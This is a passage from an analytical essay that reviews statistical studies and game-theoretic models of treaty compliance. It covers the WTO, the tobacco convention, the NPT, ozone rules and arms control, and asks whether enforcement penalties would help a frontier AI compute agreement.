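The meta-analysis researchers' own briefing lists smaller negotiating forums and better use of the negotiations themselves, alongside enforcement mechanisms, as factors that could make treaties more effective. Negotiators can choose a forum. In 1963, after talks among 18 countries on a nuclear test ban had stalled, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban in Moscow in less than two weeks. The claim that enforcement is the only design choice that helps could still hold if "design" refers to the treaty's text and the forum counts as part of its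 origins, but that makes the claim much less useful to somebody planning a negotiation. The evidence on forum size is also hard to interpret, because small groups of countries tend to take on different problems from large ones. Still, negotiators who sought an AI agreement among a few countries with many chips would be applying the meta-analysis as much as those who sought an agreement with penalties.

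The comparison covered only four of the many kinds of clause that treaties contain. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research, describes the case for giving members different obligations so that each country's duties fit its interests. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* lists other features that researchers consider essential, including a budget, a secretariat, a scientific body and the ability to change the rules later. The ability to change the rules would matter a great deal for a compute threshold, which has to fall as algorithms improve. The meta-analysis did not test these features as alternatives to penalties, so it does not show whether they work.

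Testing four mechanisms also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Hoffman and colleagues had named enforcement as a feature to examine six years before they published, and their protocol did not mention the other three, so they probably did not just pick the best of four results afterwards. But the protocol counted public criticism as enforcement, and the finished study did not. Human rights treaties rely heavily on public criticism, so under the original definition some of the 28 treaties in the bottom group might have counted as having enforcement, and the comparison would have looked quite different.

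Later versions of the claim are less cautious than the original. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman made the claim under a heading stating that enforcement mechanisms are required. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* calls enforcement mechanisms "the key adjustable factor" and extends the finding to healthcare, which was not one of the six policy domains. It does not mention that the finding came from two environmental treaties.

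### A hypothesis about security treaties

The research team's precautions, such as leaving the successful trade agreements out of the comparison, make the estimates more trustworthy. But the evidence still includes only two treaties with penalties, and none on security.

So the meta-analysis does not show that penalties improve security treaties, or estimate how much they might. It remains plausible that penalties could help in this domain, where treaties without them have no proven record of success. The claim that treaties without penalties are unlikely to be worth the effort has even less support. It would be true only if every alternative failed, and the study compared only a few, with too little data to rule them out.

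Better evidence would have to come from comparing treaties on the same kind of problem, some with penalties and some without. Ten comparable security treaties, five of each kind, could be enough. If penalties made no difference, the chance that the five treaties with penalties would all outperform the other five is one in 252. But governments have rarely put specific penalties into security treaties, so there are few to study. The meta-analysis gives negotiators of a frontier AI agreement a reason to consider penalties, but the case for including them has to come mostly from other evidence.

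## Do other statistical studies of treaties agree?

Economists, political scientists and health researchers have measured the effects of treaties on trade, smoking, nuclear weapons programmes, wildlife and pollution. Their results on trade support Poirier and Hoffman, but those on health and security are more mixed, and some suggest that treaties without written penalties have worked. Most of these researchers compared members with non-members, or the years before a treaty with the years after. Such comparisons can show that a treaty worked, but not which clause was responsible. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, came closest to isolating the effect of a penalty and found that the penalty made no difference.

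### The 2015 review of 90 evaluations

In an earlier review, *Assessing the expected impact of global health treaties*, Hoffman and Røttingen (2015) gathered 90 quantitative evaluations of treaties on trade, finance, human rights, conflict and the environment. They concluded that treaties consistently succeed in economic matters and consistently fail to achieve social progress.

This is close to the 2022 result, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the two reviews share an author and draw on the same published research. The later search covered all five subjects and found 224 studies, probably including most of the 90 in the earlier review.

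The two reviews differ in what they recommend. In 2015, Hoffman and Røttingen named three features that economic treaties had and social treaties lacked: incentives for people with the power to act, institutions that put the treaty into effect, and interest groups that push for it. Penalties were only one form those institutions could take. The three features came from comparing economic treaties with social ones, which differ in many other ways, so they are best read as hypotheses. Hoffman and Røttingen asked for experiments and quasi-experiments, which are studies that imitate an experiment when nobody can assign treaties at random.

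### Membership of the World Trade Organization

Trade is the domain with the most data, but researchers have disagreed about the effect of trade agreements since 2004, when the economist Andrew Rose reported that membership of GATT or the WTO had little or no effect on trade. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers written during that debate.

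Most of the papers use a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Researchers then check whether members trade more than the model predicts:

log(trade) = γ₁ × (both are members) + γ₂ × (one is a member) + other factors

The average estimate of γ₁ (gamma) is 0.21. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means membership raises trade between two members by e^0.21 − 1, or about 23%. The average γ₂ is 0.13, which means about 14% more trade between a member and a non-member. With the estimates grouped by paper, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in trade between members runs from roughly 15% to 32%.

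Taken literally, the individual estimates range from membership almost eliminating trade to multiplying it 3,000 times. Much of the variation comes from method. Estimates are smaller in papers that leave out domestic sales, probably because their data don't show firms switching from customers at home to customers abroad. They are larger in papers that don't use the currently recommended estimator, which can handle pairs of countries with no trade. With all the recommended methods together, the expected effect on trade between members rises to about 50%.

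Campos and colleagues also made their own estimates, 38% and 54%, using data from 1948 to 2019. The lower estimate excludes the general fall in the cost of trading across borders, while the higher one includes it as an effect of the WTO. They found no clear sign that journals had favoured positive results. They suspect that Rose's null result helped prevent this bias by starting a debate in which a paper supporting either side was worth publishing.

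This is good evidence that the trading system works, but weak evidence about penalties. A country that joins the WTO accepts lower tariffs, common rules and the risk of authorised retaliation all at once, and the membership variable can't separate their effects. The variable also treats GATT and the WTO as the same thing. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the WTO removed that veto in 1995. Separate estimates for the years before and after 1995 would be more informative about enforcement.

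Selection could still account for part of the effect, since governments may join when they are already opening their economies. The 14% rise in trade with non-members is consistent with selection, but also with Campos and colleagues' explanation that some reforms made on joining benefit outsiders.

### The tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which governments adopted in 2003, promotes measures such as higher cigarette taxes, smoke-free workplaces and advertising bans, but has no penalty for members that ignore it. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) tested its effect in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, using data from 71 countries where more than 95% of the world's cigarettes are smoked.

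With 181 countries in the convention, there were too few outsiders to serve as a comparison group, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. They did this in two ways:

- An interrupted time series extends the trend from before 2003 and checks whether consumption departed from it afterwards.
- An event model predicts each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003, and compares the predictions with what people actually smoked.

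Neither method showed a significant change in the worldwide decline in smoking, whether the researchers counted from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the convention became binding on each country. Results varied widely between groups of countries, however. Compared with the event model's predictions, annual consumption fell by more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult in high-income and European countries and rose by more than 500 in Asia and in low- and middle-income countries.

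Five years later, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*. They also used interrupted time series, but they covered 170 countries, excluded China, and counted smokers instead of cigarettes. They looked at people under 25, the age when smoking usually starts, and people aged 45 to 59, an age when many smokers quit. They estimated that, over the decade after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more quitters than earlier trends implied.

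Leaving out China probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues repeated their time-series analysis without China and got the same global result. The choice of outcome may matter more, because if fewer teenagers take up smoking, total cigarette sales will barely move for years, since most smokers started long before. Both teams also had to assume that the earlier trend would have continued without the convention, which is hard to check. If tobacco companies were about to expand in poorer countries, the convention could have prevented a rise in smoking and still appear to have had no effect.

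Paraje and colleagues found steeper declines in countries that raised tobacco taxes by at least ten percentage points around the time they ratified the convention. The taxes probably caused much of the decline, but it is unclear whether those governments would have raised them anyway. If the convention persuaded even some of them to do so, it saved lives despite having no penalties.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

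Among treaties with a substantial statistical literature, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for a frontier AI agreement. All but five of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes 13 earlier studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

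Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, and used that likelihood as a guide to how much the country wanted nuclear weapons. Then they matched each member with a non-member that looked very similar. In the matched data, the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, a reduction of about 83%.

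Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. Two governments might have the same income, alliances and hostile neighbours, but one secretly wants a bomb and stays out of the treaty, while the other has no such plans and joins. Researchers would credit the treaty with a difference that existed all along. Governments have good reason to hide this kind of ambition. CSIS reports that, according to Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks, the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but it still warns that the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify statistically. Few countries have tried to build the bomb, so reclassifying a handful of secret programmes can change a study's conclusion.

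The largest newer study also concerns the NPT. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow argues that states judge the treaty by its track record. An earlier version of the argument (Kaplow 2014) describes many agreements as bargains in which each state gives something up on condition that others do the same. States can't be sure what the others are doing, so they become more willing to comply after years with few violations and more willing to cheat when cheating is widespread. Kaplow's statistical tests on members' weapons programmes support this. The pattern is more encouraging for mature treaties than for new ones. An AI agreement would begin with no track record, which makes early and visible verification more valuable.

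If these estimates are roughly right, the NPT is an important exception to the 2022 finding that security treaties had no measurable average effect. The treaty's text contains no enforcement mechanism, but its members accept inspections, gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and know that powerful countries may respond to a weapons programme with sanctions or force. Fuhrmann and Lupu measured the combined effect of all this.

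### Are there rewards for joining human rights treaties?

Poirier suggested that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for a diplomatic reward. Nielsen and Simmons (2015) had already looked for such rewards in *Rewards for Ratification*. They studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention Against Torture, and an optional part of each that lets individuals complain to an international committee. They compared countries that ratified with similar countries that had not, and held actual human rights conditions constant.

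Nielsen and Simmons found almost no evidence that countries were rewarded for ratifying the covenant. Ratification was associated with $1.25 more foreign aid per person from a given donor over six years, which was not statistically different from zero. They tried 448 other versions of the aid analysis, and only 16 supported a reward. Officials in Norway and Germany told them that aid did not depend on ratification. They also searched 34,335 European Union press releases and 3,625 American press briefings, and found little sign of extra praise for countries that ratified.

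There were small exceptions. Ratifying the covenant raised the chance of a new trade agreement with another member by 2.5 percentage points over six years, and accepting individual complaints about torture raised it by 2.6 points. Neither detectably increased trade, and investment treaties, if anything, became less likely.

The aid data can't exclude a reward worth more than a third of normal aid, because the confidence interval for the covenant extends to $2.74 per person and the average aid from a donor was $7.40. The study also measures ratification, whereas Poirier's argument is about signing, and a government might sign in the hope of a reward that never comes. Nielsen and Simmons reasonably reply that repeatedly disappointed governments would eventually stop expecting rewards. Their evidence makes it doubtful that outside rewards explain why repressive governments join, but it doesn't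 rule out other motives, such as impressing voters at home.

### Ozone clauses with and without penalties

Trade agreements offer a better way to study penalties, because many contain promises on other subjects and only some of those promises are enforceable. Lundberg and colleagues used this difference to study ozone-depleting chemicals, which countries had already agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They found 44 trade agreements with a clause on these chemicals. In 36 of them, a country could take a partner that broke the clause to dispute settlement and might eventually win the right to retaliate against its exports.

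The researchers followed countries for three years before and three years after they signed each of 265 trade agreements. For each chemical, they measured the gap between a country's consumption and its Montreal target. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in gap after signing = b₁ + b₂ × (ozone clause) + b₃ × (enforceable ozone clause)

Here b₁ is the effect of a trade agreement with no ozone clause, b₂ is the extra effect of including a clause, and b₃ is the extra effect of making that clause enforceable. Of these, b₃ is very nearly what a treaty negotiator would want to know.

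Trade agreements without an ozone clause led countries to use more CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, although on average they stayed within their targets. Agreements with a clause led CFC consumption to fall further below the target. Enforceable clauses had no more effect than unenforceable ones on the use of CFCs or of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

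Lundberg and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this result. Most countries were already using less than the Montreal Protocol allowed, so a penalty for exceeding the limit threatened hardly any of them. The protocol was also itself binding and allowed a violator's privileges to be suspended, so even the "unenforceable" clauses referred to a treaty with some means of enforcement.

The small number of agreements may be another reason. Only eight of the 44 had clauses without dispute settlement. If each agreement counted once, the difference between the two groups would have to reach about 0.77 standard deviations, close to a large effect, to be statistically significant. The study had data on several countries and years for each agreement, which helps, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from penalties. Governments also reported their own consumption, so the data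 could miss the deliberate cheating that penalties are meant to deter.

The same study found that as targets tightened for one group of chemicals, countries used more of a substitute that the protocol did not yet regulate and that is a powerful greenhouse gas. A limit on only training compute could similarly lead developers to shift computation from training a model to running it.

### Child labour bans and the wildlife trade

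A clause can also backfire. *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and colleagues, 2023) found that trade agreements without a ban on child labour reduced child employment and increased school enrolment, while agreements with a ban increased employment among 14- to 17-year-olds and reduced enrolment. The first finding makes the 2022 meta-analysis's link between GATT and lower child labour more believable, because it comes from a different method and a different set of agreements. The second is a reason to check what a clause does before attaching a penalty to it.

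Research on the convention that restricts trade in endangered species seems to support enforcement more strongly. Heid and Márquez-Ramos found in *Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife* that animal populations grew by 20% after the convention began to cover their species, and that countries with thorough enforcement accounted for the increase. The Animal Welfare Institute reports that in the version published in 2023, populations in countries with strict enforcement were up 66% after 20 years.

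However, "enforcement" here means a government applying the rules to smugglers and traders inside its own borders, whereas a treaty penalty applies to the government itself. Countries that police the wildlife trade well probably also spend more on rangers and reserves, which would help animals with or without the convention. For AI, the finding is relevant to whether a government could control its own companies, but it doesn't help predict whether a threat from abroad would restrain that government.

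### Which studies isolate a penalty?

The table sorts the main studies by what differed between the groups or periods that the researchers compared.

| Study | What differed | Main result | Isolates a treaty penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | WTO or GATT membership | 23% more trade between members | No |
| Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues | Before and after the tobacco convention | No global change in smoking | No |
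| Paraje and colleagues | Before and after ratifying the tobacco convention | 24 million fewer young smokers | No |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu | NPT membership | Pursuit of nuclear weapons about 83% less likely | No |
| Nielsen and Simmons | Ratification of human rights agreements | Almost no outside rewards | No |
| Heid and Márquez-Ramos | Species coverage and domestic enforcement | Populations up 20% | No |
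| Lundberg and colleagues | Dispute settlement for ozone clauses | No difference for CFCs or halons | Yes |

The only direct test of a penalty found no benefit, but it looked at ozone, where most countries were complying comfortably. Members of an agreement to limit frontier AI training would be much more tempted to cheat, because cheating might give them a military or economic lead. Penalties could matter more there than they did for ozone, but that prediction depends on a theory of why states break their promises.

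## Why would penalties make states comply, and when are they unnecessary?

The simplest theory treats breaking a treaty as a calculation. A government compares what it would gain from a breach with what it expects to lose, and it complies if

gain < d × r × L

Here d is the chance that others detect the breach, r is the chance that they respond once they know, and L is the loss their response imposes. L includes losses the treaty doesn't provide for, such as the loss from a rival deciding to break the treaty too.

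Suppose a government gains 10 from a breach and loses 30 if other governments respond. Inspectors detect nine breaches in ten, but other governments respond to only a fifth of those detected. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 30 = 5.4, which is less than 10, so the government still gains by breaching. Even perfect inspection would raise the expected loss only to 6. The table shows the expected loss for other values.

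| Chance of detection | Response unlikely (r = 0.2) | Response likely (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.6 |

Tripling the chance of detection changes the government's decision only if a response is likely. The expected loss from a breach then rises from below 10 to well above it, whereas it stays below 10 if a response is unlikely. The 2022 meta-analysis may have found no benefit from oversight mechanisms because governments seldom acted on what inspectors found.

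Fred Iklé asked about this problem in the title of a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree with him that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. They also quote the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argue instead that likely discovery deters a violator even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. That is true of breaches that are valuable only while secret. If discovery wiped out the whole gain in the example, the breach would be worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. But a finished AI model still works after other governments discover it, so its owner would keep much of the gain.

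### Penalties without a world government

Because there is no authority above states, the most obvious loss a violator faces is the end of cooperation. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, which models this situation, has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s, according to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai.

In a simple model, two states decide each year whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, a state gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

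Repetition can change this. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Cheating now gains a state 2 this year but costs it 2 in every later year. If a payoff next year is worth δ (delta) times as much as the same payoff today, holding back is better when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, so cooperation lasts unless governments care very little about the future. Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If cheating goes unnoticed for k years, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.9 would be deterred if others noticed within six years, but one with a δ of 0.8 would be deterred only if they noticed within three.

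The model also assumes that the game continues after one state cheats. If the cheater gained a decisive military lead, the other state might not be able to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation would be less of a deterrent.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Ending cooperation to punish a cheat also hurts the states that do the punishing. In a simple example, five countries share a polluted sea. A clean-up by one country costs it 10 and gives all five a benefit of 4. If all of them clean up, each gets 5 × 4 − 10 = 10. If one stops, it gets 4 × 4 = 16 and the other four get 16 − 10 = 6 each. If the four punish it by stopping too, everyone gets 0. The four would rather tolerate the cheat and keep their 6, and because the cheat knows this, the threat doesn't deter it.

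With three countries, the threat is credible because if one stops, the other two each get 2 × 4 − 10 = −2 if they continue, so they are better off abandoning the clean-up. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if members want to stay in it and would want to carry out the punishments it relies on. In models like this one, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the costs and benefits, and very large groups can do so only when there is little to gain. This is another reason to start an AI agreement with the few countries that have the most chips.

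A penalty aimed only at the violator, such as a trade sanction, avoids the collapse of the whole agreement, but the country that imposes it bears a cost. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, argues that states supply too little enforcement because even those that don't contribute to it benefit. Suppose a sanction costs the country that imposes it 8 and is worth 3 to each of ten members, including itself. The group gains 30, but the country that acts loses 5 overall, so each member waits for another to do it.

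Fear of retaliation lowers r further. Yang notes that only powerful countries can use reprisals effectively, which are responses that would be illegal if the other side had not broken the law first. He concludes that the vast majority of treaty violations go unanswered. A written penalty can help by settling in advance who must act and how, but it doesn't remove the losses a state may suffer by acting.

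### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that governments make this calculation often. Officials have limited time, so they usually follow an established rule unless something important has changed. Governments also help write the treaties they join, so the terms tend to suit them, and they feel some obligation to keep legal promises. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes think the usual reasons are that the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the required changes take time. Political scientists call this the management school because its remedies are clearer rules, technical help and negotiation.

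Its best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, as the treaty required. An expert group found that most of the countries that had not reported were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Fining them would not have helped them produce the data. Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases in which the United States seriously had to decide whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

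They admit, however, that nobody can test their assumption that states generally tend to comply. They adopt it because they find it useful for studying how to improve compliance. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an untestable assumption isn't evidence that penalties are unnecessary.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answer with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by three quarters. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals chose easier music. Compliance with treaties may likewise be high because the treaties are shallow.

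Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Different payoffs would change these figures, but a penalty large enough to enforce a modest commitment could still be far too small to enforce an ambitious one.

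The history of arms control fits this theory fairly well. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement that froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. A second agreement, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Neither side needed much enforcement to keep promises like these.

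Downs and colleagues also give an example of compliance improving after penalties became stronger. From the 1950s to the 1970s, oil tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit of oil at sea. From 1978, governments required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

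All three parts of the deterrence condition probably improved at once. It is easier to check a ship for a tank than to catch it discharging oil in mid-ocean, port officials can act without waiting for other governments, and detention is expensive. The larger penalty therefore can't explain all of the improvement in compliance. The penalty also fell on shipowners, who are much easier to punish than a major power.

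Some of the later arms agreements are hard for the enforcement school to explain. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30% and their warheads by 40%, with no provision for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the treaty may have been less deep than it looks. They may be right, but a critic could use the same kind of argument to explain away almost any deep treaty. They also acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they complain that diplomats don't know how to produce such changes on purpose.

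For frontier AI, the enforcement school has the better argument about large, deliberate breaches. A useful compute threshold would stop leading developers from doing training runs they would otherwise do. The agreement would therefore be deep by definition, and high compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with it. The management school is more helpful with smaller discrepancies, such as honest disagreements over how to count a run's FLOP, because an automatic penalty might discourage governments from reporting such a run at all. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which police often don't enforce against drivers who exceed them slightly. They expect less tolerance in security treaties, where the stakes are higher.

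### Why few treaties contain penalties

Even if deep treaties need penalties, few have them, partly because a penalty may deter some states from joining. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, follow the economist Scott Barrett in saying that an effective agreement needs the major countries to take part, make deep commitments and comply with them. Improving participation, depth or compliance may make one of the others worse.

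In a hypothetical group of ten countries that pollute equally, all ten would join a treaty without penalties, but they would agree to cut their emissions by only 5%. Four would join a treaty with penalties and cut theirs by 40%, which would reduce the group's total by 16%. The treaty with penalties would reduce total emissions more unless the six countries outside it increased theirs by more than about 18%. For AI, a single country outside the treaty with enough chips could do the training that the members had given up, so negotiators would need to include every country with a large supply.

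The conflict between depth and participation may be weaker than this example suggests, since enforcement mechanisms had no significant effect on ratification in Bernauer's study. But negotiators may have weakened the obligations so that reluctant countries would ratify, which would not show up in ratification figures.

Major powers can also keep penalties out of treaties. Hovi and Skodvin point out that treaty negotiations often work by consensus, so each major country has a veto over enforcement. They expect the United States to support penalties that would change other countries' behaviour a lot and its own very little. The prediction is less clear when penalties would constrain everyone, as they would with frontier AI. The United States would have to decide whether limits on Chinese developers were worth equally firm limits on its own, and China would face the same decision.

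Leaders may even want penalties to be mild. Downs and colleagues argue that in trade, politicians know a powerful industry may someday demand protection, so they prefer a penalty that prevents constant cheating but still lets them breach the agreement in an emergency. A government that agreed to an AI limit might also want to be able to breach it in case it fell behind a rival.

### Inspections that reveal too much

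In some cases the obstacle to an agreement is inspection, which is needed to detect violations before anyone can penalise them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to the balance of power that the race would produce anyway. A state can ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors in to verify that it is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that states still seldom make such agreements because the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country win a war.

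They model one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. If the monitors catch it cheating, the agreement ends and both sides go back to arming or fighting. In simplified notation, the first state complies when

δ × [p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ δ × p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and d is the chance that monitors notice an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding the race, G is the gain from successful arming compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. This is a version of the deterrence condition in which others always respond to a breach they detect.

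Monitors must be much more reliable when a secret effort can succeed quickly. With δ = 0.95, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.1, they need to catch the effort about 39% of the time if it has a 10% chance of success in each period, and about 93% of the time if that chance is 20%.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If adequate monitoring needs a detection rate of 64%, but anything above 50% would expose too many military secrets, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

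Without this conflict, they find, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side would respond. With good enough monitoring, the second state would be no worse off than in an open race, and both would save the cost of racing. That result is encouraging for AI, but it assumes that the monitoring state can still respond as well as it could have without the agreement. That might not be true if it had closed its own data centres to comply.

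The historical evidence supports the theory. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, although the conflict between transparency and security can't explain all of that spending.

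### Treaties that need no penalty clause

Some agreements give members no reason to cheat. If countries agree on a radio frequency for aircraft in distress, a country that picks a different one endangers its own pilots. Hovi and Skodvin call these coordination problems. A state loses by breaching such an agreement, so even a small chance of confusion is enough to make it comply without a penalty.

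Governments are tempted to cheat on trade agreements, but an injured country can retaliate on its own by raising tariffs on the violator's goods, and its protected industries may welcome this. GATT members collectively authorised sanctions only once. Yet according to Downs and colleagues, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it brought under GATT between 1974 and 1994, with or without GATT's approval. Such retaliation may explain why trade treaties in the 2022 meta-analysis worked even without an enforcement mechanism.

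The same response works poorly in other fields. Yang notes that if one country pollutes a river, its neighbours only make things worse by polluting it too, and no decent government would respond to torture with torture. A limit on AI training falls between trade and pollution. If one country broke it, the others could resume training to try to erase the violator's lead, but they would also bring back the danger that led them to sign.

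### Is a superintelligence race a trust dilemma?

Some researchers argue that an agreement on the most advanced AI would need much less enforcement than this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start by assuming, as supporters of a race usually do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and care most about survival.

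They then argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished, because it would expect to be at the winner's mercy. The system might escape its developers' control, and a system able to defeat any army would threaten the state that built it. If the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. A rational state would therefore prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

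Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma. The table compares one state's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described above with those in Katzke and Futerman's example.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

(Their own table has to be read with the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

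In the trust dilemma, a state that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too. If p is now the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

or when p is greater than 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because its job is to reassure. They doubt that a treaty would need enforcement, and suggest that the prospect of war between the great powers may be deterrent enough.

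The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2 here. If a government valued it at 9, it would comply only if it were at least 50% confident that its rival would too. At 11, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Leaders who believed their engineers could control a superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly.

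Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In this one, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government focused on its own survival would go ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would too, compared with the 11% in the earlier example. Adding the risks of war and of a coup at home would lower the confidence required. If those risks raised the total danger of racing to 30%, confidence of 70% would be enough.

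Other critics doubt that both sides want restraint. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States is trying to stabilise. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes an agreement work even between states with hostile aims, which partly answers this objection. But the agreement works because the other side responds to cheating, so the model supports relying on deterrence more than on trust.

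A compute threshold would also apply well before anyone had built a superintelligence. A training run slightly above the limit might give a country better weapons or more profitable software, with little risk of catastrophe. At that stage the incentives look more like a prisoner's dilemma, even if the final step to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman limit their claim accordingly. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. Such agreements work best when inspectors can tell military use from civilian use and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions but AI in general would not.

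Penalties could make it easier for rivals to reassure each other. If the government that values racing alone at 11 and mutual restraint at 10 expected a penalty of 5.4 for racing alone, it would value that option at only 5.6. It would then hold back if it were at least 19% confident that its rival would do the same. The rival could make the same calculation and would have more reason to trust that government. But both would have to believe that other governments would impose the penalty on a major power, and they would probably judge that by what happened to earlier violators.

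## What happened when weapons and environmental treaties were broken?

Countries that broke earlier treaties faced very different consequences. Greece lost access to a carbon market within months of a finding that its emissions records were inadequate. The Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons, secretly built the world's largest programme to make them, and was never penalised. The outcomes depended more on who had to approve a penalty, and whether the violator could leave the treaty before it took effect, than on how serious the breach was.

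### The Montreal Protocol and the return of CFC-11

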